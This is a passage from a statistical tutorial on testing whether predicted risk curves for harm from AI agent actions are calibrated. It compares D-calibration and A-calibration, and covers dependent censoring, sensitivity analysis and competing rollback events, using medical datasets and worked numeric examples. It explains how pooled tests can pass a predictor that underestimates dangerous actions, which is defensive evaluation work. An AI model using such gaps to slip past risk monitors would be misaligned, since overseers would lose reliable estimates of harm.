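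P(U ≤ u | x) = P(T ≥ t_u | x) = S(t_u | x) = u

A variable with this property is uniform between 0 and 1, so it has a 10% chance of lying between 0.9 and 1, a 10% chance of lying between 0.8 and 0.9, and so on. This distribution is the same for every x, so we can pool actions with different predicted curves.

Many AI actions never cause harm and so have no transformed harm time. If an action's true curve levels off at 0.94, the argument still holds for values above 0.94. The other 94% of cases have only follow-up without harm on record, and the tests treat them as censored. Competing events such as rollbacks need separate treatment.

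The transformation also lets operators pool records without biasing the test when they watch risky actions for longer than safe ones. In the earlier example of a perfect predictor with predicted risks of 2% and 12%, this pattern of follow-up raised the pooled Kaplan–Meier risk from 7% to 9.2%. Simonsen and Waagepetersen (2025), in *A-calibration*, prove that if harm and the end of follow-up are independent given an action's features, their transformed values are independent even without conditioning on the features. This is because U has the same uniform distribution whatever the features are.

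The proof requires a continuous predicted curve. If evaluators saved only one value per day, they should interpolate between the daily values, and they also need the hour of the harm, not just the date. Otherwise, a predictor that places much of its risk on the first day will produce many identical values.

### D-calibration step by step

Haider and colleagues named their test D-calibration, short for distributional calibration. It has four steps:

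1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins.
2. For each action that caused harm, add 1 to the bin that contains its transformed harm time.
3. Spread each censored action over the bins that its transformed harm time could still fall into.
4. Compare the ten totals with n/10, the expected number per bin.

For the third step, let s be the value of an action's predicted survival curve when its follow-up ended. Any later harm would have a transformed time below s, and if the predictions are right it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and s. The share of the action that goes to a bin running from a to b is therefore

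- (b − a)/s if the whole bin lies below s
- (s − a)/s if s falls inside the bin
- 0 if the whole bin lies above s

The shares add up to 1. In Haider and colleagues' example, a patient's predicted survival was 0.25 at the end of follow-up. The bin from 0.2 to 0.3 gets 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 of this patient, and the two bins below it get 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 each.

If N_k is the total in bin k, the test statistic is

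Σ (N_k − n/10)² / (n/10)

and the p-value comes from a chi-square distribution. It has 9 degrees of freedom, because the ten totals always add up to n.

Action 0932 in the sample record had a predicted 90-day risk of 1% and was followed for 35 days without harm. Its predicted survival on day 35 was 0.996, so it adds 0.0965 to the top bin and 0.1004 to each of the other nine. Every low-risk action without harm likewise adds almost exactly a tenth to each bin, however long it has been followed.

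We can run the test on the 1,000 actions with a predicted risk of 5%, assuming constant hazards. All 48 recorded harms belong in the top bin, since no predicted curve falls below 0.95 by day 90. The censored actions add 60.7 to that bin, for a total of 108.7, and the other bins have 99.0 each. The statistic is 0.84 on 9 degrees of freedom, with a p-value above 0.999. The Kaplan–Meier risk for these actions was 6.3%, and its interval just included 5%, so a pass is reasonable. But the predicted and estimated risks did not match as closely as a p-value this near 1 suggests.

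### How spreading censored actions weakens the test

The third step assumes the predictions are right, which is the hypothesis under test. If they are wrong, the later harms of the censored actions would not be spread evenly, but the test still counts them as if they were spread evenly. So the more actions are censored, the more closely the totals match the prediction.

The effect is easiest to calculate when some actions have no follow-up. Such an action has s = 1 and adds 0.1 to each bin. If a share q of the actions have no follow-up and all the others have a known harm time, the D-calibration statistic equals (1 − q) times the statistic from the others alone. The actions without follow-up contain no information about the predictor, so they should not change the result, but they reduce the statistic.

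With q = 20%, the test would reject a correct predictor about 1.2% of the time instead of 5%, and with q = 50%, about 0.01% of the time. The factor that lowers these rates also shrinks the statistic of a wrong predictor, so the test misses errors it would otherwise detect.

Haider and colleagues warn that any model can look D-calibrated if many patients are censored at time zero, and they note that censoring in general raises the p-value of a correct model.

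### Results on eight medical datasets

Haider and colleagues used D-calibration to test six survival prediction methods on eight datasets, with 170 to 2,402 patients and 17% to 86% censoring in each dataset. The table gives the p-values for five of the methods on four of the datasets. MTLR (multi-task logistic regression) is a machine learning method that predicts a separate survival curve for each patient.

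| Method | Brain cancer (17% censored) | Mixed cancers (37%) | Rectal cancer (84%) | Breast cancer (86%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier curve | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weibull regression | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.807 | 0.988 |
| Cox model | 0.046 | <0.001 | 0.939 | 0.995 |
| Random survival forest | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.974 | 0.757 |
| MTLR | 0.688 | 0.411 | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The Kaplan–Meier curve gives every patient the same prediction, yet it passed with p = 1.000 on all eight datasets. MTLR also passed on all eight, a regularized Cox model on seven, the forest on five and the Weibull regression on three. The ordinary Cox model passed on three of the six datasets where it ran.

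The Kaplan–Meier curve passes because giving everyone the average risk is enough for calibration. Haider and colleagues prove that the curve is D-calibrated in large samples and call it the least informative model in the comparison.

The size of the p-values is more revealing. When a test works as intended, the p-values of a correct model are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Eight of the p-values here round to 1.000, which requires a statistic below about 1, whereas the average under a correct model is 9. Even one such p-value should hardly ever occur.

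Censoring explains part of it, but probably not all, because only 17% of the brain cancer patients were censored. Haider and colleagues used cross-validation, predicting survival for each fifth of the patients with a model fitted to the rest. They sorted the patients by survival time and assigned them to the fifths in turn, so each fifth had nearly the same distribution of times as the data used to fit its model.

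Cross-validation can also spread the transformed times too evenly, without such sorting. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, study the version that leaves out one case at a time. Each case helps fit the models that predict all the others, so the transformed values are not independent, and standard tests of uniformity reject less often than they should. Evaluators avoid this problem if they save every prediction before the action runs and the predictor was not trained on the outcomes in the record.

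On the rectal and breast cancer datasets, where more than 80% of patients were censored, every method passed D-calibration, with a lowest p-value of 0.757. This is worrying because the random survival forest passed on the breast cancer data despite failing a Hosmer–Lemeshow-style test at all five dates that Haider and colleagues examined. However, they used the Nam–D'Agostino version of that test, which Guffey found to reject too many correct models under heavy censoring, so some of those failures may have been false alarms.

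### Calibration at one date does not imply D-calibration, or the reverse

Haider and colleagues give two examples with eight patients each. In both examples, four patients have a predicted survival of 75% at a certain date, and the other four have 25%.

In one example, three of the four patients with the higher prediction are alive at that date, as is one of the four with the lower prediction. The predictions for that date are perfectly calibrated. But seven of the eight patients die in the lower half of their predicted curves, where only four should, because those who survive past the date live longer than their curves predicted and most of the deaths before the date come just before it.

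In the other example, four patients die in the upper half of their curves and four in the lower half, so the model is D-calibrated with two bins. But at the chosen date, two of the four patients in each prognosis group are alive, whereas the model predicted three in the better group and one in the worse. The patients with the better prognosis die earlier than predicted and the others later, and these errors cancel because D-calibration pools all the patients.

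The cancellation matters more for a filter that blocks risky actions. A predictor could underestimate the risk of the most dangerous actions, overestimate the risk of the safe ones and still pass a test that pools them. Evaluators therefore need a test such as GND, which checks calibration within groups of predicted risk, even if the predictor passes D-calibration.

Such disagreements also occurred in the real data. The regularized Cox model was D-calibrated on a dataset of glioma patients but failed the single-date tests at all five dates. On the brain cancer data, the Weibull regression passed at two of the five dates but failed D-calibration.

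### A-calibration

Simonsen and Waagepetersen propose a test that counts only recorded harms, rather than filling in missing ones, and adjusts the number expected in each bin for the follow-up that took place. They named it A-calibration after M. G. Akritas, who published the underlying test for censored data in 1988.

The test uses the same scale turned upside down. For each action, let

W = 1 − S(Y | x)

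An action's accumulated risk is the height of its predicted harm curve when follow-up ended, whether or not harm had occurred. The curve starts at 0 on the first day, and for an action with a predicted risk of 5% it reaches 0.05 on day 90.

If the predictions are right, harms occur uniformly along this scale. But evaluators record a harm at w only if the action was still under observation there. Let G(w) be the probability that follow-up has already ended by w for reasons other than harm. The expected number of recorded harms in a bin I_k is then

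E_k = n ∫ (1 − G(w)) dw, over the bin I_k

G is unknown, but Akritas found a way to avoid modeling it. An action is still under observation at w only if it has caused no harm and its follow-up has not ended. Under the hypothesis these are independent, with probabilities 1 − w and 1 − G(w). Their product is the share of actions still under observation at w, which the record shows directly. Writing Ĥ(w) for the share of actions whose accumulated risk is at most w,

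1 − G(w) = (1 − Ĥ(w)) / (1 − w)

and therefore

E_k = n ∫ (1 − Ĥ(w)) / (1 − w) dw, over the bin I_k

The whole procedure is then:

1. Calculate the accumulated risk of every action.
2. Divide the range from 0 to the largest accumulated risk in the record into K bins.
3. Count the recorded harms in each bin, N_k.
4. Calculate the expected number, E_k, from the formula.
5. Compare Σ (N_k − E_k)² / E_k with a chi-square distribution on K degrees of freedom.

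The test has K degrees of freedom rather than K − 1 because the total number of recorded harms can differ from the expected total. Simonsen and Waagepetersen admit that Akritas's theory does not cover stopping at the largest observed value, which is necessary when follow-up has a fixed maximum length. They rely on simulations to show that stopping there works.

The factor 1/(1 − w) in the formula for E_k is the hazard of a uniform variable, so E_k is the total predicted hazard that the actions accumulated while under observation in bin k. With a single bin, E is the sum of −log S(Y | x) over all actions, and A-calibration is identical to Gong and colleagues' comparison of recorded with expected counts when all actions form one group. With more bins, A-calibration splits the same total by accumulated risk instead of by predicted risk at day 90.

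The following table applies the test to the 1,000 actions with a predicted risk of 5%, using bins that match the three 30-day periods. Each action that gets through a full period contributes a predicted hazard of 0.0171. In the first period, 980 actions got through and the other 20 caused harm, on average about halfway through the period, so the expected number of harms is (980 + 20 × 0.5) × 0.0171 = 16.9.

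| Period | Accumulated risk | Recorded harms | Expected harms | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | 0 to 0.017 | 20 | 16.9 | 0.56 |
| Days 31–60 | 0.017 to 0.034 | 16 | 13.2 | 0.59 |
| Days 61–90 | 0.034 to 0.050 | 12 | 8.4 | 1.50 |
| Total | | 48 | 38.6 | 2.6 |

On three degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.45. With one bin, the statistic is 2.3 and the p-value is 0.13, close to the GND result for the same actions. Neither version rejects the prediction, but unlike the D-calibration p-value, these p-values don't suggest an almost perfect match.

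### How the two tests compare in simulations and on patients

Simonsen and Waagepetersen compared the tests on simulated data with 100 or 1,000 cases, repeating each setting 20,000 times. The true model was exponential, with a hazard that was constant over time and depended on four features. They then tested predictions that were wrong in known ways. In some, the hazard rose or fell over time instead of staying constant. Others gave the features too much or too little influence, or left one out.

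Up to 50% of cases were censored, under three schemes. In the memoryless scheme, follow-up had the same chance of ending at each moment, however long it had already lasted. In the uniform scheme, it was equally likely to end at any time up to a fixed maximum. In the zero-censoring scheme, some cases had no follow-up and the rest had complete follow-up. Both tests used ten bins.

With 1,000 cases and 20% memoryless censoring, D-calibration rejected the correct model only 1.7% of the time, close to the 1.2% calculated above for zero censoring. A-calibration's rejection rate for the correct model approached the intended 5% as the sample grew. A-calibration also detected wrong models more often in nearly every setting. Part of that advantage could come from its higher false-alarm rate, so Simonsen and Waagepetersen lowered its significance level to match D-calibration's actual false-alarm rate.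 After this adjustment, A-calibration still had more power to detect a wrong shape.

Censoring also reduced the power of A-calibration, but less than it did for D-calibration. With 1,000 cases and a shape parameter of 0.8 times the true value, A-calibration rejected the model almost every time, even when half of the cases were censored. D-calibration had slightly more power in a few settings with little or no censoring, where it has no imputation problem.

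The gap could be larger for AI actions, where harm is rare and most records end without it. But the simulations do not show how well A-calibration works when events are this rare, because at least half of the simulated cases had an observed event, compared with only 48 of the 1,000 actions in the example.

The case study used records of 2,982 breast cancer patients in Rotterdam, 43% of whom died during follow-up. Simonsen and Waagepetersen fitted three models to 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%, then repeated this with 5,000 random splits. The table shows averages over the splits, with the calibration slope measured at five years.

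| | Weibull regression, age only | Weibull regression, all features | Random survival forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-index | 0.578 | 0.662 | 0.672 |
| Calibration slope | 0.59 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.15 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| A-calibration p-value | 0.019 | 0.114 | 0.336 |
| D-calibration p-value | 0.341 | 0.498 | 0.702 |

Going by these averages, A-calibration rejects the age-only model, while D-calibration rejects none of the three. The age-only model's slope of 0.59 is evidence of miscalibration, though its low C-index is not. In one split that Simonsen and Waagepetersen examined separately, D-calibration gave the age-only model a higher p-value than it gave the full Weibull regression.

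An average p-value is not a p-value, so 0.019 does not mean that the test rejects at exactly that level. The 5,000 splits reuse the same patients, so they are much weaker evidence than 5,000 separate studies. The case study shows that the tests can disagree on real data. The simulations are better evidence about which test to trust, because the right answer is known in them.

### A low-risk example

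Suppose 1,000 actions each have a predicted 90-day risk of 5% and a constant hazard. Evaluators follow all of them to day 90, and 75 cause harm instead of the expected 50. The harms are spread evenly between 0.95 and 1 on the transformed scale.

For D-calibration, all 75 harms belong in the bin from 0.9 to 1. The other 925 actions ended follow-up at 0.95, so each adds 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526 to the top bin and 0.1/0.95 = 0.1053 to every other bin. The totals are

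- top bin: 75 + 925 × 0.0526 = 123.7
- each of the other nine: 925 × 0.1053 = 97.4

and the statistic is

23.7²/100 + 9 × 2.6²/100 = 6.2

The p-value on 9 degrees of freedom is 0.72, so the predictor passes easily.

A direct test at day 90 needs no correction for censoring, since every outcome is known. The Hosmer–Lemeshow term for one group is (75 − 50)²/47.5 = 13.2 on one degree of freedom, with a p-value of 0.0003. A-calibration with one bin from 0 to 0.05 compares the 75 observed harms with 49.4 expected and gives 13.3, with the same p-value. Dividing that range into ten bins leaves the statistic at 13.3 but raises the degrees of freedom from 1 to 10.

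| Test | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-calibration, ten bins from 0 to 1 | 6.2 | 9 | 0.72 |
| Direct test at day 90 | 13.2 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| A-calibration, one bin from 0 to 0.05 | 13.3 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| A-calibration, ten bins from 0 to 0.05 | 13.3 | 10 | 0.2 |

D-calibration fails here because nine of its ten bins cover parts of the predicted curves that no action reached within 90 days, so everything in those bins comes from the spreading rule. In this record, D-calibration would accept a predicted risk of 5% if anywhere from 9 to 91 harms occurred, while the direct test accepts only 37 to 63.

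D-calibration is also insensitive to when the harms occurred. Suppose exactly 50 actions cause harm, as predicted, but all in the first week. Every D-calibration bin then has a total of exactly 100, and the p-value is 1. If A-calibration is run with three equal bins, the first bin contains 50 harms when 16 are expected, and the other two contain none when 16 or 17 are expected in each. The A-calibration statistic is about 104 on three degrees of freedom, which is very strong evidence that the curve is wrong.

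The p-value of 0.2 for ten bins is less typical because it depends on the 75 harms being spread perfectly evenly, at about 7.5 per bin. Real harms would be more scattered. If they fell at random, the ten-bin statistic would average about 27, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.003. Using ten bins still reduces power. If the true risk is 7.5%, A-calibration detects the error in roughly 80% of such records with ten bins and in more than 90% with one.

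### Choosing bins when harm is rare

The bins should cover only the range of accumulated risk that the actions reached under observation. If D-calibration had used two bins in the low-risk example, with a boundary at 0.95, it would not have had to spread any censored actions across bins, and its statistic would have been 13.2, the same as in the direct test. This works only when all actions have the same predicted risk and full follow-up. A-calibration handles mixed risks and early censoring, so it is the better choice for most AI records.

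Bins of equal width can weaken the test when predicted risks vary. Suppose the record of 1,000 actions also includes one with a predicted risk of 60% that finishes its 90 days without harm. The range now runs to 0.6, and with ten equal bins all 75 harms fall in the first. Fewer than one harm is expected across the other nine bins, but they still count as nine degrees of freedom, and the p-value rises from 0.0003 to 0.17. It is better to set the boundaries so that each bin has about the same number of expected harms. Evaluators can calculate the boundaries from the saved curves and the planned length of follow-up, before looking at any outcomes.

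Each bin needs at least five expected harms, as in the grouped tests, and preferably more. The low-risk record has about 49 expected harms, enough for up to nine bins. Three bins are a better choice, because with about 16 expected harms in each, they can show whether harm comes early or late. The 75 harms, spread perfectly evenly across the three bins, would give a p-value of 0.004, so the test would also detect the error in the overall level.

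As with the grouped tests, using one bin gives the most power to detect an error in the overall level, and evaluators should choose the primary test in advance. Simonsen and Waagepetersen call the arbitrary choice of bins a weakness of both A-calibration and D-calibration. They suggest future work on tests without bins, such as versions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for censored data, which would measure the largest gap between two cumulative curves.

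### Kaplan–Meier calibration

A simpler check of the whole curve averages the predicted survival curves of all actions and compares the result with the Kaplan–Meier curve of the record. Qi, Yu and Greiner (2024), in *Conformalized Survival Distributions*, measure the distance between the two curves as

(1/t_max) ∫ (Ŝ(t) − mean predicted S(t))² dt, from 0 to t_max

where Ŝ is the Kaplan–Meier estimate and t_max is the longest time in the record. They show that the squared gap at each date is the numerator of a one-group Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Since the measure leaves out the denominator, it does not take account of chance and has no p-value.

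The measure is also hard to interpret for rare harms. In the low-risk example, the gap between the curves grows to 2.5 percentage points by day 90, and the measure is about 0.0002. That looks negligible, even though the true risk is probably about 50% higher than predicted. A plot of the two harm curves, with an axis that ends at 10%, shows the problem much more clearly.

Averaging the curves also hides errors that cancel. Suppose 1,000 actions have a true risk of 2% and another 1,000 have a true risk of 12%, but the predictor swaps them. The average predicted curve is still right at every date, so Kaplan–Meier calibration doesn't detect the swap. A-calibration with one bin doesn't detect it either, since 140 harms occur and about 145 are expected. Adding a boundary at an accumulated risk of 0.02 reveals the error, because about 123 harms fall below the boundary, where 39 are expected. Qi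 and colleagues state that D-calibration and Kaplan–Meier calibration are equivalent in large samples. The swapped predictions show that this requires further conditions, because they pass Kaplan–Meier calibration even though their transformed harm times are far from uniform.

The comparison is also biased when follow-up varies with risk, because the pooled Kaplan–Meier curve is then biased. Drawing the two curves separately within groups of predicted risk reduces both problems.

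### Graphical checks of uniformity

The usual picture for D-calibration is a histogram with ten bars, which should all have the same height. The histogram is a poor guide to calibration when harm is rare. In the low-risk example, the top bar would be at 12.4% and the others at 9.7%, and most readers would consider that flat.

Analysts can also plot the cumulative distribution of the transformed values, which should follow a straight diagonal line. Suorsa and Vehtari (2026), in *Predictive Assessment and Comparison of Bayesian Survival Models for Cancer Recurrence*, warn that this plot always shows a misfit if analysts treat censored times as event times. A long record of harmless actions would look like a burst of early harms. One remedy is to draw the missing event times at random from the model's predictions, and Suorsa and Vehtari advise marking these imputed points in a different color.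 But the imputed points agree with the model by construction, as in D-calibration, so a plot made mostly of them gives little information about the predictor.

A better method is to draw a Kaplan–Meier curve with accumulated risk, W, in place of time. This needs no imputation, because censoring on this scale is independent of harm if the predictions are right. The estimated share of actions with harm should then equal the accumulated risk at every point. For the 1,000 actions with incomplete follow-up, the estimated shares are 2.0% at an accumulated risk of 1.7%, 4.0% at 3.4% and 6.3% at 5%. The curve lies above the diagonal throughout, and Greenwood intervals show how much of the gap could be due to chance.

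## When follow-up ends for reasons connected with harm

The tests so far assume independent censoring. Whether that is reasonable depends on why follow-up ended. There are four cases.

| Why the 90-day outcome is missing | Example | Effect on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up ended on a planned date | Data cut-off | Less precision, but no bias if new actions are as risky as old ones |
| Someone stopped watching because the action looked risky or safe | An operator turns off monitoring for an agent that behaves well | Bias in either direction |
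| A competing event made the harm impossible | A rollback removes a code change | The right estimate depends on whether the prediction allows for rollbacks |
| The action never ran | A filter blocks it | The highest predicted risks go untested |

### Follow-up that ends on a planned date

A planned end is the easiest case, and evaluators can check part of the assumption. They know the planned length of follow-up for every action, including those that caused harm, so they can compare early harm rates between actions with short and long planned follow-up. Suppose 204 of the 1,000 actions were newer and due to be followed for only 30 days, and 4 of them caused harm in that time, compared with 16 of the other 796. Both rates are about 2.0%. If the newer actions had a much higher rate, evaluators could group the actions by starting month or model version and estimate the risk within each group.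 The comparison covers only the first 30 days, though, and newer actions could still become more dangerous later.

### Follow-up that ends because of how an action looked

In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of censoring. Under random censoring, the end of follow-up is unrelated to the time of the event. Under independent censoring, the two may be related, but only through recorded features. Under dependent censoring, they remain related even among cases with the same recorded features.

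Dependent censoring can make a correct prediction look badly wrong. Take again the actions with a predicted risk of 5%, half of which have a true risk of 1% and half a true risk of 9%, and assume constant hazards. The prediction is right for the group as a whole. Now suppose that by day 30 the operators can tell the two halves apart, from signals that nobody records. If they stop watching the safe half, the Kaplan–Meier risk at day 90 is

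1 − 0.983 × 0.939 = 7.7%

because 98.3% of all actions get through the first 30 days without harm, but the estimate for the last 60 days comes only from the dangerous half. If they stop watching the dangerous half instead, the estimate is

1 − 0.983 × 0.993 = 2.4%

With 1,000 actions, evaluators would reject the correct prediction of 5% more than half the time in the first case and nearly always in the second. The second error is worse for safety because a predictor that reported 2.4%, about half the true risk, would usually pass.

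Grouping by predicted risk doesn't help here, because all the actions have the same prediction. Calibration plots and GND use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, so they carry over its error. A-calibration has the same problem, because the actions still under observation no longer represent the rest. D-calibration uses the predictions to fill in the missing harms, so it can hide part of the error but cannot correct it.

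If operators use only the predicted risk to decide whom to watch, censoring is independent of harm given that prediction, so it is enough to estimate risk within narrow groups of similar predictions. This independence can fail when operators also use information that evaluators don't have.

### Why nobody can tell from the record

No test can detect dependent censoring from the record alone. In the 1,000-action example, 200 actions left observation at day 30 and 264 at day 60. If they went on to cause harm at the same rate as the others, they caused about 15 harms, and the true 90-day risk is 6.3%. If none of them later caused harm, the true risk is 4.8%, and if all of them did, it is 51.2%. The record would be identical in all three cases because they differ only in what happened after observation ended.

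The same holds within any group of actions with the same features, so adding features to the record does not reveal dependence. Lillelund and colleagues credit Tsiatis (1975) with the general result that the relationship between event time and censoring time cannot generally be identified from censored data. A larger sample does not help either. With a million actions, evaluators would know the recorded harm rates almost exactly, but they would still know nothing about what happened after follow-up ended for the censored actions.

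### Weights that depend on features

If the reason for ending follow-up is recorded, IPCW can adjust for it. This requires estimating G, the probability of staying under observation, separately for different kinds of action. Suppose half of the 1,000 actions came from agents with internet access, and operators tended to lose track of those actions sooner.

| | With internet access | Without |
|---|---|---|
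| Actions at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Harms, days 1–30 | 15 | 5 |
| Follow-up ends at day 30 | 150 | 50 |
| Harms, days 31–60 | 10 | 6 |
| Follow-up ends at day 60 | 200 | 64 |
| Harms, days 61–90 | 6 | 6 |
| No harm in 90 days | 119 | 369 |

The totals are the same as before. With one set of weights for everyone, each harm in the last period counts as 1.92 and the estimated risk is 6.3%. With separate weights, a late harm counts as 3.76 if the agent had internet access and as 1.30 if it did not. The weighted number of harms is then

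52.1 + 19.5 = 71.6

or 7.2% of 1,000. The common weights gave too low a figure because the more dangerous actions were also the ones that disappeared. The correction has a price in precision: the standard error rises from 0.92 to 1.16 percentage points.

The method corrects only for features in the record. If operators act on warning signs that appear after the action starts, such as error messages on day 20, evaluators have to log those signs and update the weights as they appear. The method also works only if some actions of every kind stay under observation. If operators had lost every agent with internet access by day 60, that group would have no late outcomes to weight. With dozens of features, G has to come from a model, which may be wrong. Lillelund and colleagues note that standard software often uses one Kaplan–Meier curve for G, which is valid only under random censoring. They also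 consider it difficult in practice to estimate feature-dependent weights consistently without further assumptions.

### How far metrics can go wrong

Lillelund and colleagues ran a simulation to see how dependent censoring distorts common metrics. They generated 10,000 cases with ten features, kept the distribution of event times the same and varied only the censoring. To create dependence, they used a Clayton copula, a function that joins two distributions, here so that short event times tend to go with short censoring times. They set the rank correlation between the two (Kendall's tau) to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In each setting they fitted a Cox model and repeated the exercise 100 times. Because the event times were simulated, they could compare each metric's estimated value with its true value.

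The model got worse as the dependence between censoring and the event grew, because it was trained on distorted data. Its true integrated Brier score, the squared error of its survival probabilities averaged over time, rose from 0.090 under random censoring to 0.245 under the strongest dependence. Its true C-index fell only from 0.634 to 0.609. Estimates of these metrics from censored data became less accurate as dependence grew, and sometimes improved while the model was getting worse. The share of censored cases stayed between 68% and 75% in every setting, so it could not be used to detect the problem.

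Lillelund and colleagues list D-calibration among the measures that require at least independent censoring, but their experiment covered only the C-index and the Brier score, so they did not measure how large D-calibration's error becomes when censoring is dependent. They also describe a newer approach that replaces the Kaplan–Meier estimate inside these metrics with one that allows for dependence through a copula. The analyst has to choose the copula, and nobody can check that choice against the recorded data.

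### A sensitivity analysis for the 1,000 actions

Since the record cannot settle how risky the censored actions were, evaluators can calculate the answer under a range of assumptions. The widest range assumes nothing. If none of the 464 censored actions caused harm by day 90, the risk is 48/1,000 = 4.8%. If all of them did, it is

(48 + 464) / 1,000 = 51.2%

These bounds are certain to contain the proportion of the 1,000 actions that caused harm, provided the rest of the record is correct. But almost any prediction between 5% and 50% is compatible with them, so they are rarely enough to judge whether a prediction is well calibrated.

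A narrower analysis assumes that after follow-up ended, the censored actions had k times the hazard of those still under observation. Multiplying a hazard by k raises the corresponding survival probability to the power k. An action censored at day 30 therefore has a probability of (0.9795 × 0.976)ᵏ of reaching day 90 without harm, and one censored at day 60 has a probability of 0.976ᵏ. The estimated risk is

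[48 + 200 × (1 − (0.9795 × 0.976)ᵏ) + 264 × (1 − 0.976ᵏ)] / 1,000

With k = 2, the 200 actions contribute 17.2 expected harms and the 264 actions contribute 12.5. Adding the 48 recorded harms gives a total of 77.7, or 7.8%. The table shows results for other values of k, with 95% intervals calculated as if k were known.

| Later hazard of the censored actions, relative to the rest (k) | Estimated risk | 95% interval |
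|---|---|---|
| 0 (no further harm) | 4.8% | 3.5% to 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 4.0% to 7.1% |
| 1 (independent censoring) | 6.3% | 4.5% to 8.1% |
| 1.5 | 7.1% | 5.0% to 9.1% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 5.4% to 10.1% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 8.0% to 15.7% |

The prediction of 5% passes the test for k up to about 1.5. With k = 2, the one-group test has a p-value of 0.02 instead of 0.15. A report can say that the predictor passes unless the actions lost to follow-up were more than about 1.5 times as dangerous as those that remained under observation. Readers who know how the operators work can then judge whether that is plausible.

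If most of the 464 endings were data cut-offs, according to the recorded reasons for ending follow-up, evaluators can keep k = 1 for those and vary k only for the actions that someone chose to stop watching. The results will then vary much less.

Better still, evaluators can go back and find out. Suppose they pick 100 of the 464 censored actions at random, search the remaining logs up to day 90 and find 5 harms. The estimated risk becomes

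4.8% + 46.4% × 5/100 = 7.1%

The exact 95% interval for a proportion of 5 in 100 is 1.6% to 11.3%, which puts the overall risk between about 5.6% and 10.0%. That range allows only for uncertainty about the censored actions, but it is far narrower than 4.8% to 51.2% and requires no assumption about why follow-up ended. It does require that the logs still exist and that the sample is random, because searching only the easiest logs to reach could bring the bias back.

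### Competing events and cumulative incidence

A rollback can end the risk of harm. If an operator removes a faulty code change before it runs, the change can no longer bring down the service. But if the operator restores a database after an agent has copied it, the copy can still leak. Whether a rollback counts as a competing event therefore depends on how harm is defined.

When competing events occur, the relevant quantity is the cumulative incidence, the probability that harm occurs by time t and before any competing event:

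F(t) = P(T ≤ t, and harm comes first)

The Aalen–Johansen estimate of this probability adds up the harms over time:

F̂(t) = Σ Ŝ(tᵢ−) × dᵢ/nᵢ

At each time tᵢ when harm occurs, dᵢ is the number of harms and nᵢ is the number of actions under observation just before tᵢ. Ŝ(tᵢ−) is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of actions that have had neither harm nor a rollback before tᵢ. Each term is the chance of reaching tᵢ without either event, times the chance of harm at that point.

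Suppose all 464 endings in the example were rollbacks that made harm impossible. After the first 30 days, 780 of 1,000 actions have had neither event, and after 60 days 500 have. The estimate is

1 × 20/1,000 + 0.780 × 16/780 + 0.500 × 12/500 = 0.020 + 0.016 + 0.012 = 4.8%

Counting the 464 actions as harmless is correct here because they can no longer cause the harm, although it was a mistake when they were censored. No outcome is missing, so the estimate is a plain proportion.

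Real records usually contain both kinds of ending. If the 200 endings at day 30 were censoring and the 264 at day 60 were rollbacks, the share without either event would be 0.980 after the first period, since censoring does not reduce it. It would be 0.628 after the second. The estimate is then

0.020 + 0.980 × 16/780 + 0.628 × 12/500 = 5.5%

which neither a simple proportion nor the ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate would give.

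The estimated chance that the action causes harm is 4.8% if everything after it, including rollbacks, proceeds as usual. The Kaplan–Meier figure of 6.3% estimates how often harm would occur if nobody ever rolled anything back. A company deciding how much harm to expect next quarter needs the 4.8% figure, while someone deciding whether an agent is safe to run without supervision needs the 6.3% figure.

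The second question is also much harder to answer. The 4.8% estimate only describes what happened, so it doesn't depend on why operators rolled an action back. The 6.3% estimate assumes that the rolled-back actions were as risky as the others, but operators usually roll back the ones that worry them. If those actions would have had twice the hazard of the others, the sensitivity analysis again gives 7.8%.

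Predictors therefore have to state which of the two risks they predict. In *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) imagine a cancer treatment that has no effect on the hazard of dying from cancer but raises the hazard of dying from heart disease. The cumulative incidence of cancer death falls because more patients die of heart disease first, so someone who confuses the two risks could conclude that the treatment works against cancer. In the same way, a company that doubles its rollbacks will record fewer harms even if its agents are no safer.

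The distinction matters more when the competing event is more common. Sierra and colleagues compared prediction methods using only datasets in which about 10% or more of the cases had a competing event, a threshold from earlier work. In the example, rollbacks would account for 46%.

### Calibration plots and counts with competing events

The only change the grouped calibration plot needs is to replace one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate in each risk group with the Aalen–Johansen estimate. The GND test must also use the new estimate's variance in its denominator. With 464 rollbacks and no censoring, this is the ordinary variance of a proportion. The standard error is 0.68 percentage points, so a predicted cumulative incidence of 5% passes easily.

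For smooth curves, the competing-risks version of *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* replaces the Cox model with a Fine–Gray model. This model describes the subdistribution hazard, which is the rate of harm among all actions that have not yet caused it, including those already rolled back. Keeping the rolled-back actions in the denominator ties the hazard directly to the cumulative incidence, just as the ordinary hazard determines the survival curve. The rest of the procedure, including the ICI, E50 and E90, stays the same, and it works with any predictor that gives a cumulative incidence.

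The paper tested the curves in six sets of simulations, which included correct models, models that left out a feature or a curved effect, and new data with a different incidence. The method performed as intended. The paper also applied it to cardiovascular deaths among patients with heart failure, where deaths from other causes are a competing risk. Finally, it showed that developers can tune machine learning models using the ICI as a target.

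Tests that compare recorded with expected harms, including A-calibration, need a little more from the predictor. The expected count for an action is its accumulated hazard of harm up to the day it left observation, and with competing events that hazard is

h(t | x) = F′(t | x) / (1 − F(t | x) − F_c(t | x))

where F′ is the slope of the predicted cumulative incidence of harm and F_c is the predicted cumulative incidence of rollbacks. A predictor that gives only the first curve leaves the expected count undefined. Evaluators would have to ask for a rollback curve as well, or for the risk without rollbacks.

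### Two measures for the whole curve

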